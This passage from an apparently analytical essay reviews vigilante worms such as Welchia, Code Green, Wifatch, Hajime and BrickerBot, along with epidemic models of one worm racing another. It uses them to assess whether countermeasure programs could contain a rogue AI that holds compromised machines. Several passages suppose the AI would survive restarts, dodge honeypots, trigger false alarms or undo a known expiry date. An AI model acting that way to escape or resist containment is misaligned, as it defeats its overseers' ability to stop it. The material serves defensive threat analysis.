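Welchia's expiry date seems to have worked. In *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath*, a message to a mailing list for network operators, Brent Van Dussen (2004) estimated that people had cleaned only 20 to 30 per cent of the infected hosts. The worm appeared to have removed itself from the rest when they restarted after 1 January, and network traffic had returned to normal. On the same list, Lewinski (2004) called Welchia "basically dead". It had accounted for about half of the incoming traffic flows on Lewinski's network, where pings were now back to their pre-worm level.

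These observations come from two operators rather than a survey, and Van Dussen did not explain how he made his estimate. But they agree with each other and with what the code was supposed to do. Because the worm checked the date when it started, a machine that nobody restarted might have stayed infected for some time after New Year.

The date on which Welchia was set to remove itself was the most successful part of its design. If Van Dussen's estimate is right, 70 to 80 per cent of the infected hosts would have gone on searching into 2004 if the worm's author had relied on owners to remove it. The date also worked on machines that a kill-switch message could not have reached through a congested network.

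Welchia's expiry date was a very slow way of stopping it. The Navy's network was in trouble on the first day, four and a half months before the worm was due to expire. The visa outage came more than a month after the release, when the harm was already well known. A fixed expiry date limits how long a worm lasts, but nobody can bring it forward when something goes wrong.

The date was also public from the day Welchia appeared, when Fisher reported it. F-Secure told owners they could remove the worm by setting the computer's clock to 2004 and restarting. A rogue AI in control of a host could do the same, as Vermeer feared.

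### The dispute over the author's motive

Some security specialists doubt that Welchia was a vigilante worm. Weaver and Ellis say it opened a backdoor, a hidden way for an intruder to control the machine later. They think the worm's author patched machines to avoid infecting them twice and removed Blaster because Blaster made the machines unstable. Ken Dunham of the security company iDefense said in Route Fifty's *New worm reportedly fixes RPC vulnerability* (2003) that Welchia "masquerades as a 'good worm'" and let an attacker control the computer remotely. He had not yet completed a detailed analysis.

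The technical evidence for a backdoor is disputed. Mueller (2003), replying to a question on a security mailing list, examined how the connection worked and wrote "I wouldn't call it a backdoor". Newly attacked machines used the connection to contact the infected host, which then sent them the worm. An intruder would have needed to find a separate flaw in Welchia's own code to take over the host this way. Griffith also says the connection received new victims. This account is more specific than Dunham's early warning, and Weaver and Ellis do not explain how anyone could have used the alleged backdoor.

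Welchia did leave its hosts more exposed in another way. *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster* (Bekker, 2003) reports Symantec's warning that the worm installed a file-transfer server on every machine it infected and could make Windows 2000 machines unstable. Owners had reason to object to both, whether or not the worm's author planned to return to their machines.

The patching proves little about motive, since criminals also close the holes they come in through. But Welchia already checked for copies of itself, so it did not need the patch to avoid running twice on one machine. The expiry date is harder to explain if the motive was selfish. Someone collecting computers for later use would lose most of them on a known date, unless they planned to use them before then. The expiry date and the hidden message together make a clumsy attempt to help the more likely explanation, though a message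 inside a worm is not very reliable evidence.

The evidence about congestion is still relevant even if Welchia's author was building a botnet, because any worm has to search for hosts. A better-written worm could search more slowly, as Blaster did, but it would then take longer to reach machines that the other program was already using.

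## Models of one worm racing another

Welchia appeared a week after Blaster, when the fastest spread was over, so a defender of patching worms could blame Welchia's poor results on its late start. Nobody has tested an earlier release on the internet, but several researchers have simulated one. Two programmers also wrote anti-worms against the Code Red worm in 2001.

### Code Green and CRClean

Moore, Shannon and Brown, in *Code-Red*, report that Code Red, which attacked Microsoft's web-server software, infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours on 19 July 2001. Within a day, a contributor to the security mailing list Bugtraq pointed out that the infected machines were still open to attack, and suggested using this to neutralise the worm. Langdon (2001), in *Mitigating some of the effects of the Code Red worm*, replied that this would be on very shaky legal ground, and asked what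 would happen if a bug in the "friendly worm" wrecked somebody's server or disabled it at a critical moment.

On 1 September somebody using the name Herbert HexXer posted the code of Code Green to the same list. According to ZDNet's *Automatic patching* (2001), it was supposed to repair machines that still had Code Red, but users had to assemble it themselves, and HexXer refused responsibility for any damage. Another post contained the code of CRClean, which its author, Markus Kern, had deliberately broken. ZDNet took both posts as an ultimatum to owners that if they didn't patch their systems, somebody would find a way to do it for them.

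*A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) explains that CRClean would have waited for an attack from a machine infected with Code Red II, a later worm that used the same flaw. It would then have attacked that machine, removed Code Red II and installed itself. Because CRClean never searched for hosts, it would have avoided the search traffic that made Welchia so disruptive. However, it could not have protected a machine before Code Red II arrived, or found an infected machine that had stopped attacking others.

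Weaver and colleagues state that nobody released CRClean. The evidence that Code Green was never released is less direct. Weaver and Ellis cite it as a white worm that was written, and Welchia as one that was released. Since Code Green's code was public, a reader of the list could have run it without telling anyone. Neither worm's author is known to have explained why they only published the code, but HexXer's disclaimer and Kern's sabotage suggest that they did not want to be held responsible for the consequences.

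There is therefore no record of how well either program would have worked. Andrew Lee, writing in Virus Bulletin (2001), called Code Green an "ill-conceived piece of junk" and noted that even its author did not guarantee that it worked. Code Green also came six weeks after Code Red had infected most of the machines it would ever infect, so it could only have cleaned up existing infections.

Other people responded to Code Red II without a worm. Code Red II left a backdoor on its hosts that anyone with a web browser could use, and Weaver and colleagues mention websites that used it to switch off an infected machine's web-server software and restart the machine. This response was still an intrusion, but it did not copy itself. It illustrates Bontchev's objection that a non-replicating program could do the same job as a worm.

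### How a worm grows

Researchers model the spread of a worm with equations that epidemiologists developed for infectious diseases. In the simplest version, every machine is either susceptible or infected, and infected machines contact others at random. The rate of new infections is proportional to the number of infected hosts multiplied by the number of susceptible ones:

dI/dt = β × I × S / N

Here I is the number of infected hosts, S the number still susceptible, and N the total. The constant β is the number of hosts that one infected host would infect per hour if all the others were still susceptible.

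Shakkottai and Srikant, in *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms*, use Code Red as an example, with a β of 1.8 per hour and about 360,000 hosts. At first nearly every host is susceptible, so the number of infections grows exponentially, doubling about every 23 minutes. Once half of the hosts are infected, half of the worm's successful contacts are with machines that are already infected. Growth slows, and the number of infections levels off as the worm runs out of susceptible hosts. A plot of infections over time forms a stretched S.

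A worm needs a time of roughly ln(N)/β to reach a large share of its N hosts, which is about seven hours for Code Red. Ten times as many hosts would add only about an hour and a quarter. Shakkottai and Srikant conclude that a patching scheme that has not reached most hosts within those seven hours is "practically useless" against such a worm. Faster worms leave hardly any time to react. Slammer, for example, infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable hosts within ten minutes.

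### The Weaver and Ellis simulation

Weaver and Ellis simulated a race between two worms of equal speed. There were 300,000 vulnerable machines, and each copy of a worm probed 200 addresses per second across the internet's standard address space of about 4.3 billion. They released the second worm from a single machine once the first had infected a set share of the hosts, ranging from 0.01 to 10 per cent. They ran the simulation 100 times.

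In Weaver and Ellis's simulations, the second worm made a negligible difference if the first had already infected 0.1 per cent of the hosts or more. Even when they released it after the first had infected only 0.01 per cent, it protected less than 3 per cent of the hosts in the median run. If both worms started at the same moment, they expected the second to save only half of the hosts.

These results follow from the epidemic equation. Both worms infect the same kinds of machines, and each copy is equally likely to find the next susceptible machine. If the first worm has 30 copies and the second has one, the first will on average make 30 new infections for every one by the second. The ratio therefore stays at 30 to 1 while both worms grow, and the second ends with one host in 31, or 3.2 per cent. If the first worm has 300 copies when the second starts, the second gets about 0.3 per cent.

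The median is a little lower than this average because in a few runs the single copy finds victims early by chance and ends with a much larger share, which raises the average. In other runs it may find its first victim late, and it never makes up the delay. For a start of 30 copies against one, the standard mathematics of such a race gives a median of about 2.3 per cent, in line with the simulation.

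Chance matters even more if the worms start together. With one copy each and equal speeds, the second worm's final share is equally likely to fall anywhere between almost nothing and almost everything. The figure of one half is the average of these outcomes. An anti-worm released at the same moment as its target would still have about a one in four chance of protecting less than a quarter of the machines.

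The 0.01 per cent case, which means reacting when 30 machines out of 300,000 are infected, is already optimistic about how soon anyone would notice the first worm. At the speed Weaver and Ellis chose, a worm doubles about every 50 seconds and reaches 30 machines in around four minutes. Shakkottai and Srikant estimate that somebody would have to monitor some 28,000 of the susceptible hosts to detect Code Red, a much slower worm, within 1.4 hours, when it would have infected about 13 machines.

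To react in minutes, defenders would need an anti-worm ready in advance and a detector that could release it with little human deliberation. Weaver and Ellis say the best detectors of the time raised false alarms slightly more than once a day. A false alarm is a nuisance when it only blocks some traffic, but it could be catastrophic if it released a worm. In the exercises Smith and colleagues ran, officials took half the game to learn that an AI was behind the attack, so a government that waited until it was sure would lose far more than four minutes.

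Weaver and Ellis assume that both worms spread at the same speed, because the first worm's author could copy any technique that made the second one faster. This is too pessimistic for some real worms, such as Blaster, which searched for targets slowly enough that a competitor could have outpaced it. But a plan that depends on the opponent writing a slow worm is not reliable, and a capable AI would be less likely than Blaster's author to write one.

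The simulation also shows why the second worm would generate heavy traffic even if it won the race. Each machine it protected would still be running a worm that searched for other machines. Unless the second worm was programmed to stop, all 300,000 machines would end up sending a total of 60 million probes a second, whichever worm they had. Weaver and Ellis point out that an anti-worm released at the same time as Slammer would have been equally disruptive until it stopped spreading. A version that slowed down on congested networks would have spread more slowly than Slammer.

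### Models in which the second worm does better

Anti-worms do much better in some simulations. *Modeling and Analysis of Worm Interactions (War of the Worms)*, by Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy, simulated two worms on networks of 1,000 vulnerable machines. When the worms started simultaneously and were equally fast, the first infected up to 35 per cent of the machines at some point, and the second eventually removed it from all of them. When the second worm was twice as fast, the first infected only 2 per cent.

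The result is better because the second worm can enter machines that the first has already infected. In Weaver and Ellis's race, whichever worm reaches a machine first keeps it permanently. Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy instead assume that the second worm always recognises the first, removes it and patches the vulnerability. The second worm therefore keeps spreading through the first worm's hosts after the uninfected vulnerable machines have run out.

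They also assume that the patch travels inside the worm and works at once, without a restart. Welchia had to download Microsoft's patch and restart the computer. Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy put the patch inside the worm because, if every new host fetched it from a server, the requests would amount to an attack on that server. But carrying the patch makes the worm larger, so it takes longer to send. When they tripled the patching worm's size on the slowest connections, the first worm survived about 50 per cent longer on each machine.

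Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy warn that an extremely fast anti-worm may congest the network enough to slow its own spread, and possibly knock out routers, the devices that direct traffic between networks. Congestion from the first worm can also prevent a late anti-worm from reaching most of the machines.

Even with these favourable assumptions, the second worm had to start within half a second of the first to keep the first from reaching half of the machines. This sensitivity to delay is more informative than the exact figure, which should not be applied to the internet because every probe in this part of the simulation went to a vulnerable machine and both worms spread unrealistically fast.

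The outcome also depended on how the first worm searched for machines to infect. In one set of runs, the second worm held the first to 2.2 per cent of the machines. When the first worm directed half of its probes at its own local network, the second could only hold it to 80 per cent. Someone planning to release a second worm could not count on the first searching in a way that made it easy to contain. The equations were also least accurate with this local searching, with errors of about a third compared with the detailed simulation.

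Castaneda, Sezer and Xu (2004), in *WORM vs. WORM*, proposed converting a malicious worm into an anti-worm that disinfects the original's hosts. They simulated the idea with Code Red, Blaster and Slammer, and reported that it was effective under several ways of spreading. They also examined its effect on the network and acknowledged important limitations. Such a conversion is attractive because the anti-worm would look for the same machines as the original.

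An anti-worm that enters through the same hole as the original worm works only if that hole is still open. Weaver and Ellis report that Slammer left its hosts invulnerable to a second attack through the same hole, as Blaster did on Windows 2000. Two of the three worms in the simulations therefore blocked direct copies of themselves on at least some of the machines they infected. An anti-worm could still have protected machines that the original had not reached, but it would have had to reach them first, which is the race that Weaver and Ellis describe.

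*Models and Analysis of Active Worm Defense*, by Nicol and Liljenstam, compares several defences that try to eliminate or isolate infected hosts or automatically patch susceptible ones. They prove that these defences can be ranked by their power to fight a worm. They also calculate the total bandwidth that the worm and the defence use together, and the peak rate of searching on the network. Because of this traffic, a defence that protects more machines might still be a poor choice for a network that people need during the emergency.

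Nicol and Liljenstam consider defences that act without the owner's knowledge, and accept that this raises legal and ethical questions. They suggest that the immediate use for such defences may be on dedicated networks owned by a company or government agency.

Another favourable result relies on honeypots, decoy computers that attract attacks so defenders can detect and study them. In 2005 Schneier quoted an article about simulations in which 0.4 per cent of the computers on a network were honeypots. The worm infected 5 per cent of a network of 50,000 computers before the defence stopped it, but only 0.001 per cent of a network of 200 million.

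The improvement is smaller in absolute numbers, since the worm infects about 2,500 machines in the small network and 2,000 in the large one. The percentage falls because the large network has 4,000 times as many machines. The number of decoys grows by the same factor, from 200 to 800,000, and somebody would have to install and maintain them all before the outbreak. The article also added the condition "assuming the fix works properly", which Schneier quoted to show what was wrong with the idea.

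The favourable assumptions matter even more for digital vermin, because Vermeer's rogue AI would probably occupy many of the machines before anyone released the vermin. Only models that allow the second program to enter occupied machines give much reason to think the vermin would succeed.

### Managed patching as the alternative

Weaver and Ellis wanted organisations to combine patch management with system attestation, a check that keeps computers without the required software off the network. They argued that the combination could deliver patches faster than any worm seen up to then.

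Shakkottai and Srikant's calculations support the claim about speed, provided the updates do not all come from a few central servers. They first considered a fixed number of servers sending patches to subscribers during a Code Red-like outbreak. The servers send patches at a constant rate, while the worm spreads faster with each machine it infects. Even if each server delivered 300 patches in the time an infected machine took to infect one other, about 200,000 machines would be infected after seven hours, and clearing the worm would take about 25 hours.

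In the next version of the model, every patched machine passed the patch on to others, as in a file-sharing network. If the patch spread at twice the worm's speed, the number of infected machines peaked at around 1,000, and the outbreak ended in about five hours. If the patch spread no faster than the worm, a large fraction of the machines could still become infected.

Shakkottai and Srikant acknowledge that the same equations describe a patching worm. The benefit comes from letting copies produce more copies, not from breaking into the machines. A managed system can also save time by keeping connections to its machines open.

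The alternative takes money and effort, as Weaver and Ellis admit. An organisation needs the software, rules that apply to every site and somewhere to test patches. They thought a well-run company needed most of this anyway. But other owners may never set it up, and Code Red spread mainly because people had not installed an update that already existed. Lee complained that the customers demanding a remedy had ignored it for weeks before the worm appeared.

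Patches also take time to test, and fast delivery shortens only the wait after testing. The Navy, for example, had not finished testing Microsoft's patch when Welchia struck. A conscientious administrator has reason to check whether a patch will break something, while a worm's author loses nothing if a machine breaks.

An administrator also cannot distribute a patch that nobody has written. If people report flaws faster than software maintainers can fix them, even a perfect distribution system will leave machines exposed. Such a backlog weakens Weaver and Ellis's claim that managed patching is sufficient, but it does not make patching worms any better, because they also need a fix. An anti-worm could crudely close the hole by switching off the vulnerable service, but the owner may need that service. Virus Bulletin described BlueCode, a 2001 worm that broke the web-server software on its hosts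 instead of patching it. Lee thought it could not even claim to be benevolent.

Managed patching is weakest on a machine that an intruder already controls. Weaver and Ellis concede that malicious programs commonly disable antivirus and other defensive software, so patch management cannot reliably displace a worm either. Shakkottai and Srikant's results also depend on infected machines continuing to download patches. Managed patching could reduce the number of machines a rogue AI can enter, but it would be much less useful for recovering machines the AI had already taken.

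### Opponents that adapt and hosts that become infected again

In all of these simulations the first worm follows fixed instructions, as Blaster did, but real attackers can prepare for a rival. Weaver and Ellis say that closing the hole they had used was already standard practice for attackers in 2006, and they had heard of attackers patching unrelated holes too. To displace such an intruder, the defender needs a flaw that the intruder has not fixed.

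*Encounter-based worms* (Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy, 2007) considers the case where both worms patch the vulnerability they used to get in, so neither can infect a machine the other already holds. The second worm can still reach untouched machines first, but it can never remove the first from a machine, so the time needed to eliminate the first worm is infinite. The paper is about worms that pass between phones at close range, but the logic is the same on other networks. For a contest with a capable AI, this case is a more plausible starting point than one in which one side can always get in.

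An adaptive opponent could also exploit the defence by avoiding honeypots, or by no longer attacking other machines, which would leave an anti-worm like CRClean with nothing to respond to. It might deliberately set off false alarms so that defenders release their worm too early or stop trusting the detector. None of the simulations measures how much these tactics would change the outcome.

The models also assign each machine to one worm or the other, whereas digital vermin would share machines with the AI. Vermin that occupied every machine might still leave the AI enough computing power to run slowly.

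Models in which removal is permanent leave out the reinfection of cleaned machines, which happened with Code Red. Lee describes forums full of complaints from people who had "removed" the worm with antivirus software and then found it back on their machines, because the software had not closed the hole. The worm was programmed to stop spreading on a set date and start attacking websites, but some machines did not follow this schedule. CERT/CC, a computer emergency response centre, warned that machines with wrongly set clocks would probably start the spread again on 1 August.

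Under the epidemic equation, cleaning machines achieves little unless they are also patched. Suppose Code Red has infected nearly all vulnerable machines, and owners clean each infected machine once a day on average but leave the hole open. At 1.8 infections per hour, a cleaned machine stays clean for about 34 minutes before another host infects it. At any moment, about 98 per cent of the machines would be infected. To keep the share below half, owners would have to clean every infected machine about once every 67 minutes for as long as the hole remained open.

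## Wifatch and Hajime, worms that shut other malware out of home devices

Many home cameras and routers were vulnerable because nobody had changed their factory passwords. Two vigilante worms, Wifatch and Hajime, logged in to such devices and then blocked everyone else from getting in that way. Neither is known to have broken its hosts or attacked anybody, so they are the strongest cases for a mild vigilante worm, which occupies machines so that other programs cannot use them.

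### Factory passwords and Mirai

Many of these devices ran Telnet, an old service for logging in to a machine over a network, with a preset username and password. Anyone who knew them could take control of the device from anywhere on the internet. The Christian Science Monitor's *Your Internet router is a security risk. Here's why* cites a report by the software company Tripwire that 46 per cent of consumers and 30 per cent of technology professionals did not change their router's default password. Igor Soumenkov of the security company Kaspersky Lab says in eWeek's *Hajime Botnet Malware Observed Infecting 300,000 Unsecure IoT Devices* that "a lot of times the user cannot even modify the password." Manufacturers had little reason to help, because customers rarely demanded security updates.

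Mirai, a worm that appeared in 2016, logged in to these devices with common factory passwords and gathered them into a botnet that flooded websites with traffic. It infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day and over 600,000 at its peak, according to *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025).

### What Wifatch did on a device

Wifatch was older than Mirai. An independent researcher found it in 2014 after noticing unfamiliar processes on a home router, and Symantec (2015) monitored its network for several months before describing it publicly.

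Once on a device, Wifatch shut down Telnet and left a message in its place telling the owner to change the password and update the device's software. It also tried to remove other malware it recognised. It could set one make of surveillance recorder to restart every week. Symantec guessed that Wifatch could not defend these recorders properly and that its author was relying on the restarts to clear out any malware that had got in.

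The worm's creators called themselves the White Team. They published the source code and, after Symantec's report, a set of questions and answers. They said they had written Wifatch to learn, to understand, for fun and for other people's security. They admitted feeling bad about using other people's resources, but thought the benefits outweighed this. They also said Wifatch had stopped other malware from searching for hosts and had shut down illegal bitcoin miners. If so, it took processing power from another program, as digital vermin are supposed to do. But nobody appears to have measured how much, and routers have very little processing power.

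Estimates of Wifatch's size vary. Symantec put it at tens of thousands of devices. MajorGeeks, a software download site, reported that the White Team's own figure was 60,000, and also gave a figure of more than 70,000 routers. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the team had entered more than 100,000 devices over the previous year. These numbers may all be roughly right, because a yearly total includes devices the worm no longer held. Most hosts were routers and cameras, and about a third were in China, according to SecurityWeek (2015).

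The White Team planned to use most of its 60,000 devices to reach hundreds of thousands of smaller ones, which presumably could not run Wifatch themselves. Protecting the smaller devices would therefore have depended on keeping the ones it already occupied.

### Hajime and its signed message

In October 2016, two researchers at the company Rapidity Networks set out decoy devices to catch Mirai, whose author had just released its source code. *Hajime* (Edwards and Profetis, 2016) describes the worm they caught instead, which logged in much as Mirai did but was considerably more sophisticated. The researchers named it Hajime, Japanese for "beginning", because Mirai means "future".

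Symantec reported in 2017 that Hajime tried every username and password on Mirai's list, plus two more. It then blocked four network ports that malware often used, some of which Mirai was known to target. Its only attack code was what it needed to spread. Infected devices passed instructions to one another, so defenders had no central server to seize.

About every ten minutes, Hajime fetched and displayed a message that began "Just a white hat, securing some systems." A white hat is a hacker who works to protect systems. The worm accepted only messages signed with one cryptographic key, so the message almost certainly came from whoever controlled the worm, but the signature could not prove that it was true. Few owners would have seen the message, because it appeared on a text terminal that people rarely open on a camera or router.

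Nobody has publicly identified Hajime's author, who evidently followed the research on the worm. The author signed the message "Hajime Author", using the name that researchers had given the worm and that appeared nowhere in its code. The author also fixed the bugs that Edwards and Profetis had reported.

### How researchers counted Hajime

Herwig, Harvey and colleagues published the most detailed measurement of Hajime in *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet* (2019). Infected devices found one another through the public directory of BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. The researchers worked out which entries the worm would look up each day and, every 16 minutes, collected the addresses listed there. They then contacted each device, recorded a cryptographic key that the worm had generated on it, and closed the connection.

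The keys allowed a better count than internet addresses, which can change from day to day and which many devices can share. In China, the team found between three and four keys for every address. But Hajime generated a new key whenever its main program started, so a device that restarted and caught the worm again counted as new.

The team collected keys from 26 January to the end of May 2018 and counted how many it could reach in each 20-minute window. The number stayed at around 40,000 until late March. On 24 March, Hajime's author added an attack on MikroTik routers, taken from a leaked collection of CIA hacking tools. Most of Hajime's hosts fetched updates at midnight. The average count rose from 42,674 in the last hour of that day to 71,026 in the next, and reached 93,467 a day later.

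Hajime's author made a similar addition on 8 May, ten days after the public disclosure of a flaw in some fibre-optic routers. Within 31 hours, Hajime reached its highest count, 95,746, about a sixth of Mirai's reported peak. By 31 May the average was back to 42,042. Herwig and colleagues do not explain this decline, but it means that new methods of infection enlarged Hajime greatly for a few weeks at most.

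About half of the keys came from Brazil. Iran, Mexico, China and India each accounted for 4 to 6 per cent. The distribution could change within hours when the author added a new way to infect devices. Russia had about 500 infected devices before the March update and almost 6,000 about ten hours after it.

Herwig and colleagues used Censys, a service that scans the internet, to identify the hosts. MikroTik routers made up under 1 per cent of them the day before the author released the March update and 80 per cent the day after. The network had only about doubled, so the higher share cannot apply to all of it and presumably reflects which addresses Censys could examine. A year earlier, Kaspersky's researchers could inspect the web pages of a smaller number of hosts, and found mainly video recorders, followed by web cameras and routers.

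Kaspersky also published a much higher figure for Hajime's size, 297,499 infected hosts in April 2017, in *Hajime, the mysterious evolving botnet* on its research site, Securelist. Its researchers listed their own machine in the directory and recorded the devices that contacted it. In *Next-gen IoT botnet Hajime nearly 300K strong* (2017), Computerworld took this count to mean that Hajime was nearly as powerful as Mirai.

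But Kaspersky's figure is a total for its whole research period, and such totals grow quickly. Herwig and colleagues recorded 5.4 million addresses in four months, although they never found more than 96,000 infected devices at once. Kaspersky's total is therefore compatible with Symantec's estimate of tens of thousands. The number of devices infected at one time better measures how much computing power Hajime denied to other malware, since a device it controlled last month may be under another program's control today.

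### What a restart undid

Symantec explained that worms like Hajime usually made their changes only in a device's temporary memory. A restart erased the worm and its protection, leaving Telnet open and the factory password in place. A lasting repair requires new firmware, the software built into the device. Each model needs its own version, and sometimes someone has to install it in person. Symantec compared the result to the film *Groundhog Day* because a device might be infected with Mirai one day, Hajime after the next restart and some other worm after that.

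Devices joined and left Hajime's network quickly. Half of the keys lasted no more than about five hours, and before the March update only 18 per cent lasted longer than a day. During ten days that month when the author released no updates, about 980,000 different keys appeared in the ten most affected countries, while only about 40,000 devices were infected at any moment. On average, each infection in the network was replaced at least twice a day.

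Herwig and colleagues think devices were often restarting and catching the worm again, but they could not observe this from outside. Some of their evidence counts against it. Earlier research had found that home routers restart about once a day in developing countries and once a month in developed ones, so infections should have lasted longest in rich countries, but they were generally shorter in the United States than in Brazil or India. Some devices may have lost their connection, or the worm may have crashed.

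None of these studies timed how long a device stayed clean after a restart. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (Böck, Sundermann and colleagues, 2023) provides some indirect evidence. It compares Hajime with Mozi, a criminal botnet that also spread from device to device and closed the entrances behind it, but whose makers had programmed it to start again when the device restarted. Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, had information on 51 per cent of Hajime's addresses and only 14 per cent of Mozi's. Böck and colleagues suspect that Mozi reinfected restarted devices too quickly for Shodan to scan them. If they are right, Hajime's hosts were often open long enough for a scanner, or another worm, to reach them. The two botnets also infected different kinds of devices, which could explain some of the difference.

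Researchers disagree on whether Hajime's author ever solved this problem. Herwig and colleagues report that on 26 March 2018 the author released an update for the most common type of processor among infected devices, which let the worm run again after a restart. Böck and colleagues state that Hajime cannot do this. The author may have withdrawn the feature, or it may have worked on only some devices. Infection lengths cannot settle the question, because the worm generated a new key each time it started, whether it had survived a restart or infected the device again.

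A worm that does not survive restarts is at a serious disadvantage against one that does. Suppose a device restarts once a day, and each time a temporary vigilante worm and a permanent criminal one are equally likely to reach it first and shut the other out. Once the criminal worm gets in, it stays, so the vigilante worm has to arrive first after every restart. The chance that it does so every day for a week is 1 in 128. The even odds are invented, but worse odds for the criminal worm would only delay its takeover. Digital vermin would have the same problem if a rogue AI could survive restarts and they could not.

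BrickerBot's author avoided the problem by disabling devices outright. A milder worm could store itself permanently, but that would change the owner's device more deeply, and the device would still have its factory password if anyone removed the worm.

### Whether Hajime caused Mirai's decline

Mirai shrank while Hajime was spreading. An earlier study that Herwig and colleagues cite found 200,000 to 300,000 active Mirai infections for much of 2016 and about 100,000 in 2017. Hajime probably kept Mirai off some devices, because it blocked ports that Mirai used to infect them. But if Hajime held around 40,000 devices at a time, as it did in early 2018, it could have directly accounted for at most 20 to 40 per cent of that fall, even if Mirai would otherwise have infected every one of them.

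The records of one internet provider in Vietnam show that Mirai's infections there fell by 90 per cent between September 2016 and February 2017. This is more likely to be because somebody filtered, repaired or replaced the infected devices than because Hajime took them over and kept them. Hajime was common in Vietnam that spring, so it may have taken over some of them. But by 2018 the country had only 0.4 per cent of Hajime's keys, and Hajime should still have been common there if it had kept the devices.

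Herwig and colleagues also compared the two worms' attempts to enter home routers through a flaw that both used. Failed attempts left traces at the servers that direct internet traffic to named sites. The team recorded 125 million of these traces in a sample taken from November 2016 to April 2018, and Hajime was responsible for 97 per cent of them. Hajime therefore seems to have been far more active than Wifatch on this route, though a count of failures does not show which worm held more routers. The sample covered only about one in 65 of the relevant messages, which gives an idea of how much search traffic Hajime imposed on other people's networks. Even so, neither worm appears to have caused outages like Welchia's.

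Mirai also faced competition from the many variants that criminals released once its code was public, which fought one another for the same devices. Providers and manufacturers can also clean up devices in large numbers. 360 Netlab's *P2P Botnets* (2022) describes how Pink, a botnet that had once infected more than a million devices in China, shrank roughly tenfold in one week of July 2022, to around 20,000. 360 Netlab thought the cause was very likely a national clean-up by a major manufacturer. A manufacturer can replace the firmware, which Hajime did not do.

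Hajime had little effect on Mozi, a worm that appeared in 2019. In eight months of monitoring both, Böck and colleagues found only 611 cases in which one might have taken a device from the other, and they consider even this number too high. The two worms shared only four methods of getting into devices, so they mostly infected different ones. By then Hajime's author had stopped adding new methods. A vigilante worm can follow its opponents to new kinds of machines only if somebody keeps updating it, and a rogue AI would probably find such machines faster than Mozi's makers did.

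### One unknown person in control

By 2018, Herwig and colleagues had found no attack by Hajime, and 360 Netlab's review four years later still described spreading as its main purpose. Hajime's author apparently left the botnet idle, though criminals would have paid to use it. This is good evidence that the white-hat message was sincere, at least while the author was active.

The objection is that the safety of every host depended on one stranger. Symantec found that the author could open a command line on any infected device at any time and add new functions to the worm. Herwig and colleagues observed that almost all hosts switched to a new version of the main program soon after midnight the day after its release. If the author had decided to attack somebody, nearly the whole network could have been ready within a day or so. In April 2018 the author published a new message that may have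 worried owners, adapting Archimedes' boast that with a lever and a place to stand he could move the world.

The White Team acknowledged that good intentions would not have been enough. Wifatch also accepted only signed commands, but the team warned that "somebody could steal the key, no matter how well I protect it", and thought it more likely that a bug would let anybody in. Asked whether people should trust them, they answered, "Of course not, you should secure your device."

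Hajime had at least one such bug. According to Radware's *Hajime*, Edwards and Profetis found a weakness in the encryption of its command channel, and the worm's author later replaced that encryption. Publishing the weakness therefore made the botnet harder for others to interfere with, but it also helped an unknown intruder improve a worm. Symantec was uneasy about researchers acting as free quality control.

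In August 2017 a correctly signed file appeared that prepared Hajime for ordinary PCs and lacked the usual white-hat statement. 360 Netlab's *Is Hajime botnet dead?* considered two explanations, that the author was expanding to PCs or that somebody had stolen the signing key. The team thought the first more likely but could not be sure. A government that released a worm to fight a rogue AI would face the same uncertainty if the worm received unexpected commands with a valid signature.

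### Hajime after its last update

Böck and colleagues report that Hajime received no updates after 2018, yet its average daily size between July 2022 and February 2023 was still about 14,300 devices. It was shrinking by 11 or 12 devices a day, and at that rate it would have taken more than three years to disappear. The latest published sighting appears to be from June 2023, more than six and a half years after the worm was discovered, when the team repeated some of its measurements.

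Hajime survived for years and kept blocking entry points on thousands of devices without any help. But unlike Welchia, it had no expiry date, and it kept breaking into new devices, possibly after its author had lost interest. The lack of known misuse is weaker evidence of good intentions after 2018 than in earlier years, because the author may no longer have been able to misuse the worm.

Stopping such a worm can be difficult even for somebody who controls it. In late 2023 an unknown party sent Mozi's hosts an update that removed the worm and installed itself instead. *MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, 2026) still found an average of 12,501 infected hosts a day in 2025, as Mozi had kept spreading through the same flaws. With a worm like Hajime, even a successful stop command would leave each device unprotected until somebody secured it.

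Other malware still has many devices to infect. In March 2026 the US Justice Department and authorities in Canada and Germany dismantled the online infrastructure of four botnets that had compromised more than three million devices, according to Krebs on Security. IntelFusions' *FlyLegit botnet hijacks Linux and IoT devices for DDoS* (2026) describes another botnet that was still growing in December. FlyLegit gets in through weak Telnet passwords and several known flaws, including a fibre-optic router flaw that Hajime's author used in 2018. It shuts down competing programs and survives a restart.

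## BrickerBot and Silex, programs that disabled insecure devices

BrickerBot, which appeared in 2017, and Silex, which appeared in 2019, kept criminals from using insecure devices by stopping the devices from working at all. Security specialists call this bricking, because the device becomes about as useful as a brick. In the worst cases, the programs wiped the device's software but left the electronics intact, and the device would not run again until somebody reinstalled the software by hand. A rogue AI that could act only through a network would have trouble reviving such a device, which gives bricking an advantage over occupying a device as a way to deny compute. Hajime, which occupied devices, may have kept other programs off many of them only until the next restart.

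### How the programs reached their victims

Neither BrickerBot nor Silex appears to have copied itself from one device to another, although the antivirus company Bitdefender called Silex a worm and writers often compare BrickerBot with Mirai.

BrickerBot used factory passwords to break into devices, as Mirai did. It then sent them damaging commands but installed nothing that could attack other devices, according to CyberScoop's *Malware that bricks insecure IoT devices might be anti-botnet vigilante tool*. Radware, the security company that discovered the program, notes in *BrickerBot* that the threat therefore could not grow exponentially.

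The attacks came from devices that BrickerBot's author already controlled. Radware's *BrickerBot only attacks compromised devices* counts 223 of them around the world, nearly all of which seemed to be other people's outdated equipment. Each one waited until an infected device probed it, then attacked that device. When Radware connected to one of the 223 as a test, the device began attacking a decoy on the same internet connection within seconds, made exactly 90 attempts and stopped. CRClean, the unreleased anti-worm of 2001, would have waited in much the same way but then installed itself on the attacker.

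Radware warned that Hajime's search for new hosts would also provoke BrickerBot. One vigilante program could therefore destroy devices that another was protecting.

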